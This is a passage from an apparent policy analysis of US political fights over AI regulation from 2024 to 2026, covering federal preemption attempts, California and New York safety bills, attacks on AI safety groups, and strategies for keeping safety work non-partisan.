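The first big fight over preemption began in May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz suggested a ban on state AI regulation at a hearing. The House put a ten-year version in Trump's budget bill. Senate rules allow such a bill to pass by a simple majority only if its provisions mainly concern money, so Cruz tied the ban to federal grants for AI and broadband. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired. Opponents warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not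 just of $500 million in new money.

The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts the last few days. On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban that would spare state laws on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the text might not protect those laws. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. By late Monday Blackburn had abandoned the deal. The Senate removed the ban early on Tuesday, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

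The 99 votes to remove the ban exaggerate the opposition to it, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he could see he had lost, and other supporters probably did the same. The dissenting Republicans who defeated the ban talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Parents whose children had died also lobbied against it, as did a majority of Republican governors, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

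AI safety groups deserve part of the credit, because Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the analysis and the campaign around it. But Transformer argues that the vote was more a victory for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety, and that a ban covering only laws about extreme risks would have passed. The claim about a narrower ban is a guess, but a reasonable one, since Blackburn had accepted a ban that did not protect such laws.

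The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether calling safety groups "woke" or "doomers" works. Those labels were hard to use against a coalition that included Bannon, Republican governors and churches, and the industry's main arguments were about China and the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules.

### Trump's order

House Republicans tried again in November, this time seeking to add the preemption language to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). That attempt also failed. A draft executive order on the same subject leaked on 20 November, and the White House appeared to put it on hold, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

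Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws within 90 days and to withhold some remaining broadband money from the states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the effect of these measures depends on courts, agencies, and how much each state wants the money.

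Trump gave three reasons for the order: fifty sets of rules would be hard on start-ups, some states were forcing "ideological bias" into AI models, and some were regulating beyond their borders. His example of a state forcing bias into models was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which does not address catastrophic risk. The order also mentions the race with foreign adversaries, but not effective altruism, safety groups or Anthropic.

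The claim that AI rules are a way of imposing left-wing views appeared in Cruz's letters in 2024 and later in an order with legal force, which is moderate evidence that this attack influenced policy. There is no comparable evidence that the other attacks did. Trump had been trying to remove AI rules since his first week in office, so the complaint about bias may have been a justification for something he wanted anyway.

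In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own proposal. It would have let states protect children and consumers and punish fraud, but not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The proposal would have barred laws like California's.

The administration called Anthropic "woke" in February, but its hostility to the company did not stop it from reacting to evidence that Anthropic's new model, Mythos, could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, White House officials briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.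 The order that followed in June made the review voluntary.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

Two California bills are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, which dealt with catastrophic risks from advanced AI and reached Governor Newsom a year apart. Opponents falsely told the public that SB 1047 could send software developers to jail, and Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53, which faced no false claim nearly as prominent. Because the bills also differed in content, their outcomes are not strong evidence that the attacks worked.

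They were far from identical. The table also includes New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Developers, computing providers and auditors | Developers | Developers |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
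| Developer's annual revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million |
| Outside audit | Compulsory | Optional, but developers disclose whether they used one | Optional, but developers disclose whether they used one |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
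| Result | Vetoed | Law | Law |

SB 1047 was unusually demanding. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time, and the European Union's negotiators never considered a compulsory shutdown switch. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI said it had not opposed the bill.

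Newsom's position had also changed. After the veto he commissioned a report from outside experts, who in June 2025 recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and third-party testing. SB 53 included much of what they recommended. With so many differences, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the jail claim.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't settle whether the attacks influenced it, because a politician may not give the real reason. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, who supported the bill, did not believe at all that Newsom found it "insufficiently comprehensive", and thought heavy lobbying and political calculation were more likely reasons. If so, lobbying by large companies explains the veto at least as well as the false claims do. Their effects are hard to separate because some of the same firms both lobbied and made false claims.

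The attacks may still have had an indirect effect. Wiener's second bill was much less demanding than SB 1047, and anyone who had watched the campaign against the first bill would have expected another. But losing to honest criticism would have made him just as cautious, and much of the criticism of SB 1047 was honest.

### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a stronger form than the final law. The bill's sponsors had wanted outside evaluations and whistleblower protections, but both were dropped before it became law. Transformer ran the headline "Hochul guts the RAISE Act" on 12 December, and in another headline described her as trying to turn it into a copy of SB 53.

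The timing is consistent with the governor having acted out of fear. Leading the Future had made Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, its first target the month before, and Trump signed his order against state laws that same week. But the governor could have vetoed the act if fear had been the main motive. The act may have copied California's thresholds because companies prefer to follow one set of rules, and CSIS attributes the loss of the outside evaluations to fierce opposition from industry.

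California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and New York did much the same. The campaign against METR cannot have caused either deletion, because it began a year later. In 2026 Illinois approved SB 315, which makes outside evaluation compulsory. By then Trump had threatened to sue states over their AI laws, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, and super PACs were spending millions on congressional races. The Illinois bill's passage suggests that the attacks had not made strong AI laws politically impossible.

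### Congress in December 2026

The most serious federal proposal so far is the Great American AI Act, the draft that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in June. It would ban state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, names some of the laws the draft would override. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Another, which the draft would override only in part, requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate.

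LawAI, whose analysis had helped defeat the ban a year earlier, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but advised against passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. It also expected opposition from both parties, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* was no more hopeful about its chances. Some safety groups were among the draft's most effective opponents, so the attacks on such groups aren't needed to explain why it stalled.

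The president's "hoax" posts in September did not unite his party in Congress behind him. In *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, Touchberry (2026) found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their parties, although Democrats generally wanted stronger rules. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) reported a broader willingness to regulate but expected regulation to take time.

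As of early December, Congress has passed neither a safety law for advanced AI nor a general ban on state laws. The new Democratic majorities have put the subject near the top of their agenda. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, wants compulsory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He was answering a letter in which Senator Hickenlooper (2026) of Colorado asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" that included support for third-party evaluators. Two months after the campaign against METR, both senior Democrats were seeking more of the kind of evaluation it does.

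Hickenlooper also suggested a special committee on AI that would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. Republicans could quote that suggestion to argue that AI safety is a Democratic cause. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require, and at least 11 to override a veto by Trump.

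### Effects short of legislation

Officials can change policy without a vote, for example by renaming a programme. Commerce Secretary Lutnick echoed Cruz's argument about censorship when he renamed the federal testing institute in 2025, which is fairly strong evidence that the attacks led to the new name. But CSIS notes that Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that a series of international summits on AI safety became the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in India. Cruz's letters about woke standards probably didn't cause those changes. Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, days before the British announcement, could have had some influence.

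The legal costs and insurance refusals that followed OpenAI's subpoenas are the best-documented harm. The link is direct, because recipients hired lawyers to answer the subpoenas and insurers could read about them. However, the subpoenas came from a company defending itself in a lawsuit, not from a political party.

Anthropic lost government business, but the attacks evidently did not deter Coefficient Giving, the field's main private funder. Its AI grants grew several-fold while the attacks were going on. The director of the federal testing centre was dismissed, but no public evidence ties the dismissal to the charges against AI safety work.

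Officials may have become wary of particular experts, since some White House staff shared the critics' complaint about METR's ties to AI companies. But Senator Hawley held a hearing with METR's president, so the attacks' effect seems to depend on what an official already thought of the industry.

Self-censorship is the hardest effect to measure. A researcher who drops a project to avoid trouble rarely announces it, and an aide who decides not to call an evaluator leaves no record. People who say they were intimidated may also be exaggerating for sympathy. A confidential survey of researchers and congressional staff, repeated over several years, would be much better evidence than the available anecdotes. Few cases are known so far, which may mean that self-censorship is rare or that it goes unreported.

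### Did the attacks backfire?

On 15 September, the day after Trump's posts, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) attributes the push to panic about AI, which is the likeliest cause. Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay had alarmed Congress that week, and the two senators had worked together on AI since 2023. They would probably have asked for the vote even if Trump had not posted.

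Polls showed attention to AI rising sharply in September, but Coxon's resignation and the break-in at Hugging Face were in the news at the same time. No one has separated the effect of the attacks from that of the events they were responding to. The campaign also did not win METR its place inside Anthropic, because the company had already promised to admit outside evaluators.

There is stronger evidence that attempts to block regulation backfired than that insults did. Transformer quotes Jason Hausenloy, who thought the ten-year ban had "awakened a new, populist coalition", and Adam Thierer, a longtime opponent of AI regulation, who was dismayed by the same development. Their agreement makes the claim more credible because they are on opposite sides and only Hausenloy welcomed the change. Both were describing a reaction to a policy, though, not to insults.

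The clearest backfire happened in court, where Anthropic would have had a much weaker free-speech case before Judge Lin without the officials' angry posts.

### The campaign against disinformation researchers

The closest precedent for the attacks on AI safety groups is the campaign against academics who studied false claims on social media. In 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public and two other organisations formed the Election Integrity Partnership. Its analysts looked for false claims about how to vote and who had won, and reported some to the social media companies, which decided what to do. By the researchers' own count, the companies labelled, blocked or removed about a third of the reported links.

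Critics had reasonable questions. The partnership was in contact with the federal agency that helps protect elections, and the First Amendment does not let the government use private researchers to suppress speech that it may not suppress directly. In 2021 some of the same people tracked claims about vaccines, and one of their messages to the companies included true stories that might discourage vaccination.

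Critics' most popular accusation, that the partnership had tried to censor 22 million tweets, was false. The researchers had counted roughly that many tweets on the stories they studied, and had reported about 3,000 to Twitter. Mike Benz, the founder of the Foundation for Freedom Online, did much to spread the censorship story. In September 2026 the foundation compared the AI safety field to "the early growth of the censorship industry", so at least one organisation has taken part in both campaigns.

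The pressure became serious when Republicans took control of the House in January 2023. Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, led a new subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government, which demanded the researchers' emails and questioned them for hours behind closed doors. Jordan subpoenaed Stanford in April. In May, America First Legal, a group founded by the former Trump adviser Stephen Miller, filed a lawsuit in Louisiana against Stanford, the University of Washington and several researchers. Stanford reportedly spent millions of dollars on lawyers.

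The observatory's director, Alex Stamos, stepped down that November. In June 2024 Stanford let the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, run out, and the observatory's election work ended. Jordan celebrated the news as a victory for free speech. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said its work on child safety would continue. It also said the founding grants were nearly spent, which is a serious alternative to political pressure as an explanation.

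The University of Washington's centre had belonged to the same partnership as Stanford's and faced the same committee and lawsuit, but it kept its staff and studied rumours about the 2024 election. The attack alone was therefore not enough to end a research programme. It seems to have ended Stanford's because the money was running out at the same time and the university did not replace it. The National Institutes of Health froze a planned $150 million programme on health communication in 2023, and in that case officials did blame legal threats.

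The government went further once Trump returned to office. He signed an order against "federal censorship" on his first day. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation announced it would no longer support misinformation research that people could use to restrict protected speech, and cancelled hundreds of grants on misinformation, diversity and related subjects.

The researchers and their allies did fairly well in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs, who accused the Biden administration of censorship, had no standing to sue because they had not shown that the government caused social media companies to restrict their posts. The majority also thought many of the trial judge's factual findings were wrong. It did not decide whether officials had ever put illegal pressure on the companies. A federal judge also dismissed a suit by Elon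 Musk's company X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and concluded that X wanted to punish the group for its speech.

The rulings on grants were mixed. In June 2025 Judge Lin, who would later hear Anthropic's case, ordered several agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. Two months later a judge in New York refused to order the National Science Foundation to restore grants for 16 states.

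The observatory's election team was already gone by the time the Supreme Court ruled. Lawyers' bills and resignations can end a target's work years before a judgment, even if the target wins nearly every argument.

### How far the precedent applies

AI safety groups have some of the same weaknesses. Most are small, and answering a subpoena, which would have been expensive for Stanford, could close a group with one employee. The groups are closely connected, in ways critics can show in a diagram, and some have links to government or to the companies they study. Critics in both campaigns raised a fair question but combined it with a false claim.

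The biggest difference between disinformation research and AI safety work is funding. Disinformation researchers worked mostly at universities and relied heavily on federal grants, which the government could cancel. METR and most of the leading safety groups rely on private donations, so the National Science Foundation can't cut their funding, but it could still shrink if Dustin Moskovitz changed his mind or Anthropic's share price fell. RAND has federal contracts and is more exposed to federal cuts.

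AI companies have also behaved differently from social media companies. After 2022, social media companies cut the staff who worked with researchers and restricted access to their data. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators in. But a company that decided the evaluators had become a political burden could end their access just by not renewing an agreement.

Disinformation research was easy to present as partisan because it often involved judging what Republican politicians and voters had said. Testing whether a model can break into a computer requires no such judgment, and most Republicans still say they want stronger AI rules. Opponents have tried to remove this difference by using "safety" to mean censorship. Evaluators would help them if they started grading models' political answers.

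The last condition is control of Congress. Jordan could subpoena Stanford because his party had just won the House. The subpoenas known to have reached AI safety groups came from OpenAI rather than Congress. From January 2027, Democrats will decide which witnesses congressional committees call, so for the next two years the campaign against AI safety groups will not have the congressional subpoenas that did Stanford the most damage. The executive branch can still cancel contracts and open investigations, and the House could change hands again in 2028.

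### The cases compared

In the table, "strong" means that documents or a good comparison connect the attack to the outcome, and "weak" means that the evidence is little more than timing.

| Case | Outcome | Evidence that the attack caused it |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about SB 1047, 2024 | Legislators softened the bill, then Newsom vetoed it | Moderate for some changes of wording; weak for the veto |
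| "Woke" and censorship charges against the federal institute, 2024–25 | New name and narrower instructions, but testing continued | Fairly strong for the name; weak for later staff and budget troubles |
| Ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Not a real test, since the labels played little part |
| OpenAI's subpoenas, 2025 | Legal costs and refused insurance; SB 53 became law anyway | Strong for the costs; none for any effect on the law |
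| Pressure on the RAISE Act, late 2025 | Signed after Hochul weakened it | Weak; lobbying and the wish to match California explain it as well |
| Trump's order on state laws, December 2025 | Threats of lawsuits and lost funds | Moderate for the charge of ideological bias; none for the charges about effective altruism |
| "Radical left" charge against Anthropic, February 2026 | Lost military work and a wider federal ban, which a court found unlawful | Weak for the military work; strong that officials' hostility widened the ban |
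| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Stalled | None; objections to preemption explain it |
| Campaign against METR, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI let METR in; some White House officials stayed wary | None for lost access; weak for the officials' distrust |
| Campaign against disinformation researchers, 2023–25 | Stanford's election work ended; agencies froze or cancelled funding | Strong for the legal costs and frozen funding; moderate for Stanford's decision |

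## Ways to keep safety work from becoming a partisan target

By December 2026 the attacks had not turned most Republican voters against AI rules or kept evaluators out of the leading companies. But Stanford's election researchers lost their programme before the Supreme Court ruled in their field's favour, so AI safety groups have good reason to protect themselves early. These groups and their allies have tried or debated several ways to stop AI safety from becoming one party's cause. Few of these methods have been tested in controlled experiments on AI, and some of the best evidence comes from climate change and other subjects.

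### Keeping to one cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, imagines an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She gives television interviews about it but also posts constantly about zoning reform, so people would reasonably wonder how real the asteroid was. The essay separates the politics that AI safety cannot avoid, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics", which covers everything else, such as immigration and the Middle East. It proposes that safety organisations take no position on unrelated subjects, that people in prominent safety jobs keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

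Experiments on public trust in other scientists support part of this advice. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following year, Floyd Zhang ran an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans and told some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who heard about it trusted *Nature* much less and asked for fewer of its articles on Covid vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. In a 2017 study, John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 Americans posts by a fictional climate scientist. Calling for action on climate change did not noticeably hurt the scientist's credibility, but calling for more nuclear power plants did. So researchers can probably argue for most policies in their own field without losing much trust, but they may lose a lot of it by endorsing a candidate.

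The attack on METR also shows how supporting another cause in public can expose a safety organization to partisan criticism. The Foundation for Freedom Online put the METR chief executive's support for open borders in the summary at the top of its article. The foundation would have had less material for its attack if the chief executive had never discussed immigration in public.

Restraint by individuals would do less for the field as a whole, because its main funder openly supports other causes, including zoning reform. Opponents also called METR "far-left" with almost no evidence, so even a perfectly disciplined organisation could expect attacks. The essay concedes that hostile groups will keep trying to push the issue towards one party, but argues that this is a reason not to give them material to use. One reader replied that Richard Stallman, a campaigner for free software, posts about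 dozens of subjects without anyone doubting his sincerity about climate change. That sincerity may be obvious to people who follow him, but the essay's concern is about losing other people.

### Messengers each party trusts

David Sacks has attacked effective altruists more than he has attacked people who worry about jobs or children's mental health, even though those people are often more hostile to technology. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht suggests this is because "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators", so Sacks could insult them without starting a fight inside his own party. If that is right, safety groups need Republicans who would object on their behalf.

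Some Republicans already support parts of the safety agenda. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) names the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser among those who signed the Humans First letter with Steve Bannon. A year earlier, 40 state attorneys general, including the Republican attorneys general of Tennessee and New Hampshire, had urged Congress to reject a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Joins Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment*. The Senate's vote to remove the ban is the best evidence that conservative messengers can change an outcome in AI policy. But many of them were defending the powers of their states, and it is unclear whether they would work as hard for a federal testing law.

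A field experiment on climate change, reported by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues in 2021, gives more direct evidence. For a month, online advertisements in two competitive congressional districts showed conservatives and evangelical Christians explaining why they took climate change seriously. The advertisements increased by several percentage points Republicans' understanding that climate change was happening, harmful and caused by people. That is a useful gain for a month of advertising, but the study does not show how long it would last if a president called climate change a hoax.

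Trusted messengers also have their own aims. In March 2026 conservative and family groups, including the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, formed the Alliance for a Better Future and planned to spend at least $10 million that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). By the autumn the alliance was running its pro-AI advertisement against Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and Gage lists it as an ally of Leading the Future. Its members may see no contradiction, since a conservative can want to protect children from chatbots and also want Democrats to lose. But a safety group that was counting on the alliance to support rules for dangerous models would have been disappointed. A coalition only has to agree on the next vote, so safety groups have to win their allies over again for each bill.

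### Public First Action's conservative project

Public First Action has made the best-documented attempt to persuade conservatives. Its founders are the former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Since October 2025 Stewart has also chaired the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). A fellow there later filed the only outside brief supporting the government against Anthropic, so it would be hard to dismiss Stewart as secretly a Democrat.

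The group had already bought advertisements for individual Republicans. In February 2026 its Republican super PAC promoted Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to keep AI chips away from foreign adversaries (Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026)). In June it spent nearly $880,000 in one week on Representative Celeste Maloy's primary in Utah. Stewart told the Deseret News (2026) that the group wanted "reasonable guidelines for AI development". Maloy had worked for Stewart in Congress and succeeded him, so AI may not have been the only reason the group chose her race.

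The larger project began on 17 July with a budget of $15 million. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), more than $7 million of that went into a first round of advertisements supporting Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. The group also planned to poll conservatives about AI and to advertise for a dozen more Republicans who had backed tighter controls on chips and other sensitive technology. Other advertisements would support members of Congress who had kept preemption out of the annual defence bill. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the aim as increasing support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. This helps explain why the group paid for advertisements about Hawley, who was not up for election in 2026.

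The budget was a little under a fifth of the $80 million the group said it had raised by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group's Republican super PAC had only about $315,000 in the bank at that point, so most of the project's money had to come from new gifts or the parent nonprofit.

Stewart said that the people running AI companies had spent millions telling Washington "any guardrail is an attack on innovation", but that "Republicans know better". This message suits an audience that distrusts large technology companies, though critics can easily reply that Public First Action's best-known donor, Anthropic, is itself an AI company. The announcement emphasised China, chips and states' rights, which many Republicans already cared about, and had little to do with AI systems escaping human control.

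The choice of Donalds is odd because Leading the Future, Public First's main opponent, was backing his campaign for governor of Florida with $5 million in February. Either his record on AI is vague enough to please both networks, or each hoped to influence him. A viewer who saw both sets of advertisements would have learned very little about what he would do.

The conservative Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* described the project without hostility. Two months later the same newspaper published Crozier's article on Anthropic's allies, so this coverage did not protect the wider field. In November, four of the five Republicans Public First backed in the main contested races lost, but so did most vulnerable Republicans.

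There is no public evidence on whether the advertisements changed conservatives' opinions. The group could have tested this by running the advertisements only in randomly chosen areas, then asking people the same questions in areas with and without them, ideally again after Trump's posts in September.

### Security, children, jobs and faith

Advocates can try to give each audience a reason it already accepts for supporting the same rule, an approach called framing. For example, they could argue that testing a model before release might keep a weapon from an enemy, protect a child from a dangerous chatbot, or give workers time to adjust.

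Security arguments poll best among Republicans. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), surveyed about 750 Republican voters in May, and 83% were at least somewhat concerned that adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI. Letting the government test advanced systems for national security risks before release had 77% support, with 13% opposed. ARI campaigns for AI rules, and it told respondents that Trump was considering the testing plan, a strong party cue. If Trump's name added 15 points, as it did on average in Barber and Pope's experiment, support without it would still have been about 62%.

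Family and faith groups also cite polls on AI. The Washington Stand's *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026), from a Christian conservative news site, presents AI partly as a danger to women and children and cites an Institute for Family Studies survey of 6,200 voters, in which 71% had a negative view of how AI would affect society. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) also reports that Americans want safeguards by nine to one. In competitive Senate states, 55% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its potential, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026). All of these organisations favour AI rules, and none of the results compares one argument with another.

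A proper message test would randomly split a sample in half and give each half a different argument for the same law. Researchers have tested environmental messages this way, with mixed results. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2013 that describing pollution in terms of purity and contamination, which appeals to many conservatives, nearly closed the gap between conservatives' and liberals' environmental attitudes. But Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found in 2016 that presenting climate policy as good for health, the economy or the community won no more support than talking about climate risks. Describing a problem differently may change how people feel about it without making them support a particular policy.

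The federal testing centre is better evidence for framing safety work as security than any poll. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the centre's name but kept its tests for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. An office with "AI ethics" in its title seems unlikely to have done as well.

The way advocates frame AI safety can also change the resulting law. Officials who see AI as a contest with China may test Chinese models, keep the results secret and oppose any slowdown at home. A senator concerned only with children might accept a deal like Marsha Blackburn's short-lived one in 2025, which gave up state laws on catastrophic risk. Advocates can reduce this danger by using arguments that fit the rule they are proposing. National security is an honest reason to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but a poor reason to make companies report how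 many jobs they expect to automate.

### Spreading the money and naming the donors

The AI safety field depends heavily on Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, and its main political network depends on Anthropic. Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when the companies go public, and wants them to spread their money over many organisations with different views, which could include conservative, pro-technology and union-aligned groups. A single tight cluster of groups is easy to attack, and opponents can cancel out its spending cheaply. Leading the Future spent $8 million in the Manhattan primary, less than half of what Alex Bores's supporters spent, and Bores still lost.

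Some safety groups and individual donors have begun funding candidates of both parties, spending $48 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). One donor, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active among New York's effective altruists. He gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed willing to take AI risks seriously, because he feared that industry money would frighten politicians into silence.

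Leicht's proposal would fund more groups, but the critics object to where the money comes from. If Anthropic's employees fund 30 new groups instead of three, a journalist like Crozier will have 30 supposedly independent groups to connect to Anthropic. To answer the critics, the field needs donors with no stake in an AI company and no history in effective altruism. METR's donors include large American foundations. That did not prevent the attack on METR, but it made the "far-left" label easy to refute. Leicht also considers the case for concentration, in which one well-funded network chooses the right target and puts everything into it. That may work for a single bill, but it leaves the whole field exposed if the effort fails.

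Disclosing donors is easier than finding new ones, but few political groups disclose enough. Anthropic disclosed that it had given money to Public First Action, but the group's other backers are not public, according to Citation Needed, which tracks political money. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns against hidden political money, does not accept a good cause as an excuse for it. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), its report, counts Anthropic's gifts with those of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president in a total of more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors.

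Naming its donors may make a safety group's advertisements less persuasive. In a 2013 experiment, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an advertisement in which an outside group attacked a candidate. Those who also learned who had paid for it thought better of the candidate. But a group whose advertisements work only because viewers don't know who paid for them has little ground to complain about its opponents' anonymous accounts. A critic who later discovers a hidden donor will also do more damage than naming the donor on the group's website would have done.

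### Keeping tests apart from campaigns

An evaluator that takes no position on legislation gives both parties less reason to distrust its results. METR's president told the Senate that he aimed to supply reliable facts, and Casper and Mindermann left policy out of the Singapore research agenda. Other fields formally separate analysis from policymaking. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot write aviation rules, and no more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost without recommending how to vote. Politicians of both parties denounce estimates they dislike, but Congress keeps relying on the office's work.

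The Foundation for Freedom Online described safety researchers as "ostensibly neutral experts" and treated their neutrality as a disguise. The charge is more plausible when the same people do both safety work and political advocacy, as the Center for AI Safety employees who founded Humans First did. A convincing separation of the two would cover staff, board members and money, and include METR's own rules on conflicts of interest.

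If evaluators stayed completely silent, legislators deciding whether to require tests would not hear from the people who have run them. Kotcher's results suggest that experts can usually recommend a policy in their own field without losing credibility. Evaluators could explain what a model did, how sure they are, and what a proposed test could and could not detect, while advocacy groups argue for the bill. Because the field is so small, some people do both jobs and would have to give one up.

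### Answering attacks or ignoring them

There is little evidence that correcting a false claim strengthens it, which is a reason people sometimes give for not responding. In a study published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave corrections to more than 10,000 people on 52 political issues and found almost no sign that the corrections made people believe the false claim more firmly. In a related study of Trump's 2016 campaign, corrections made his supporters' beliefs more accurate without changing how they felt about him. If AI is similar, a good rebuttal could convince a Republican that METR is not on Anthropic's payroll and still leave them disliking METR.

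Johnston answers critics openly in his study of the September backlash, and his admission that safety groups deserve scrutiny too makes the rest more believable. Amodei replied more gently to Sacks in October 2025, listing what Anthropic and the administration agreed on. Four months later, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Politeness evidently did not protect the company much, though this isn't a clean test because its quarrel with the Pentagon came in between.

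Ignoring an attack makes sense when hardly anyone has seen it. The Acutus articles had almost no readers before Johnston exposed the site, although exposing it was worthwhile because of who seemed to be behind it. Once an official repeats a false claim, silence becomes riskier, since busy legislators may assume nobody disputes it. Removing the cause of a complaint works better than ignoring or rebutting it. The claim that SB 1047 could send developers to jail lost its basis when legislators deleted the bill's perjury clause. METR answered one charge that it lacked independence by refusing donations from AI companies' employees.

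### Where the strategies collide

Paid outreach to conservatives invites accusations of astroturfing. Public First Action can argue that it advertises under its own network's names, but critics who already think safety groups hire a few Republicans for show will see a $15 million project as confirmation. Volunteer groups look more authentic, and Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that they have received far too little money. Yet a donor who pays to build a popular movement is doing part of what The Dossier accused Humans First of. Whether a funded group is astroturf depends on whether its members are real, whether they can choose their own positions, and whether the group says who funds it.

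Populist arguments also carry risks. The Humans First letter objected to letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes how that language can unite unlikely allies, but it may repel other people. In a March survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% said AI was moving too fast, but 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic. A campaign that treats AI and everyone who builds it as the enemy could lose some of the optimists who want AI to slow down. Attacking unelected elites could also hurt evaluators, since the Foundation for Freedom Online makes much the same complaint about unelected experts.

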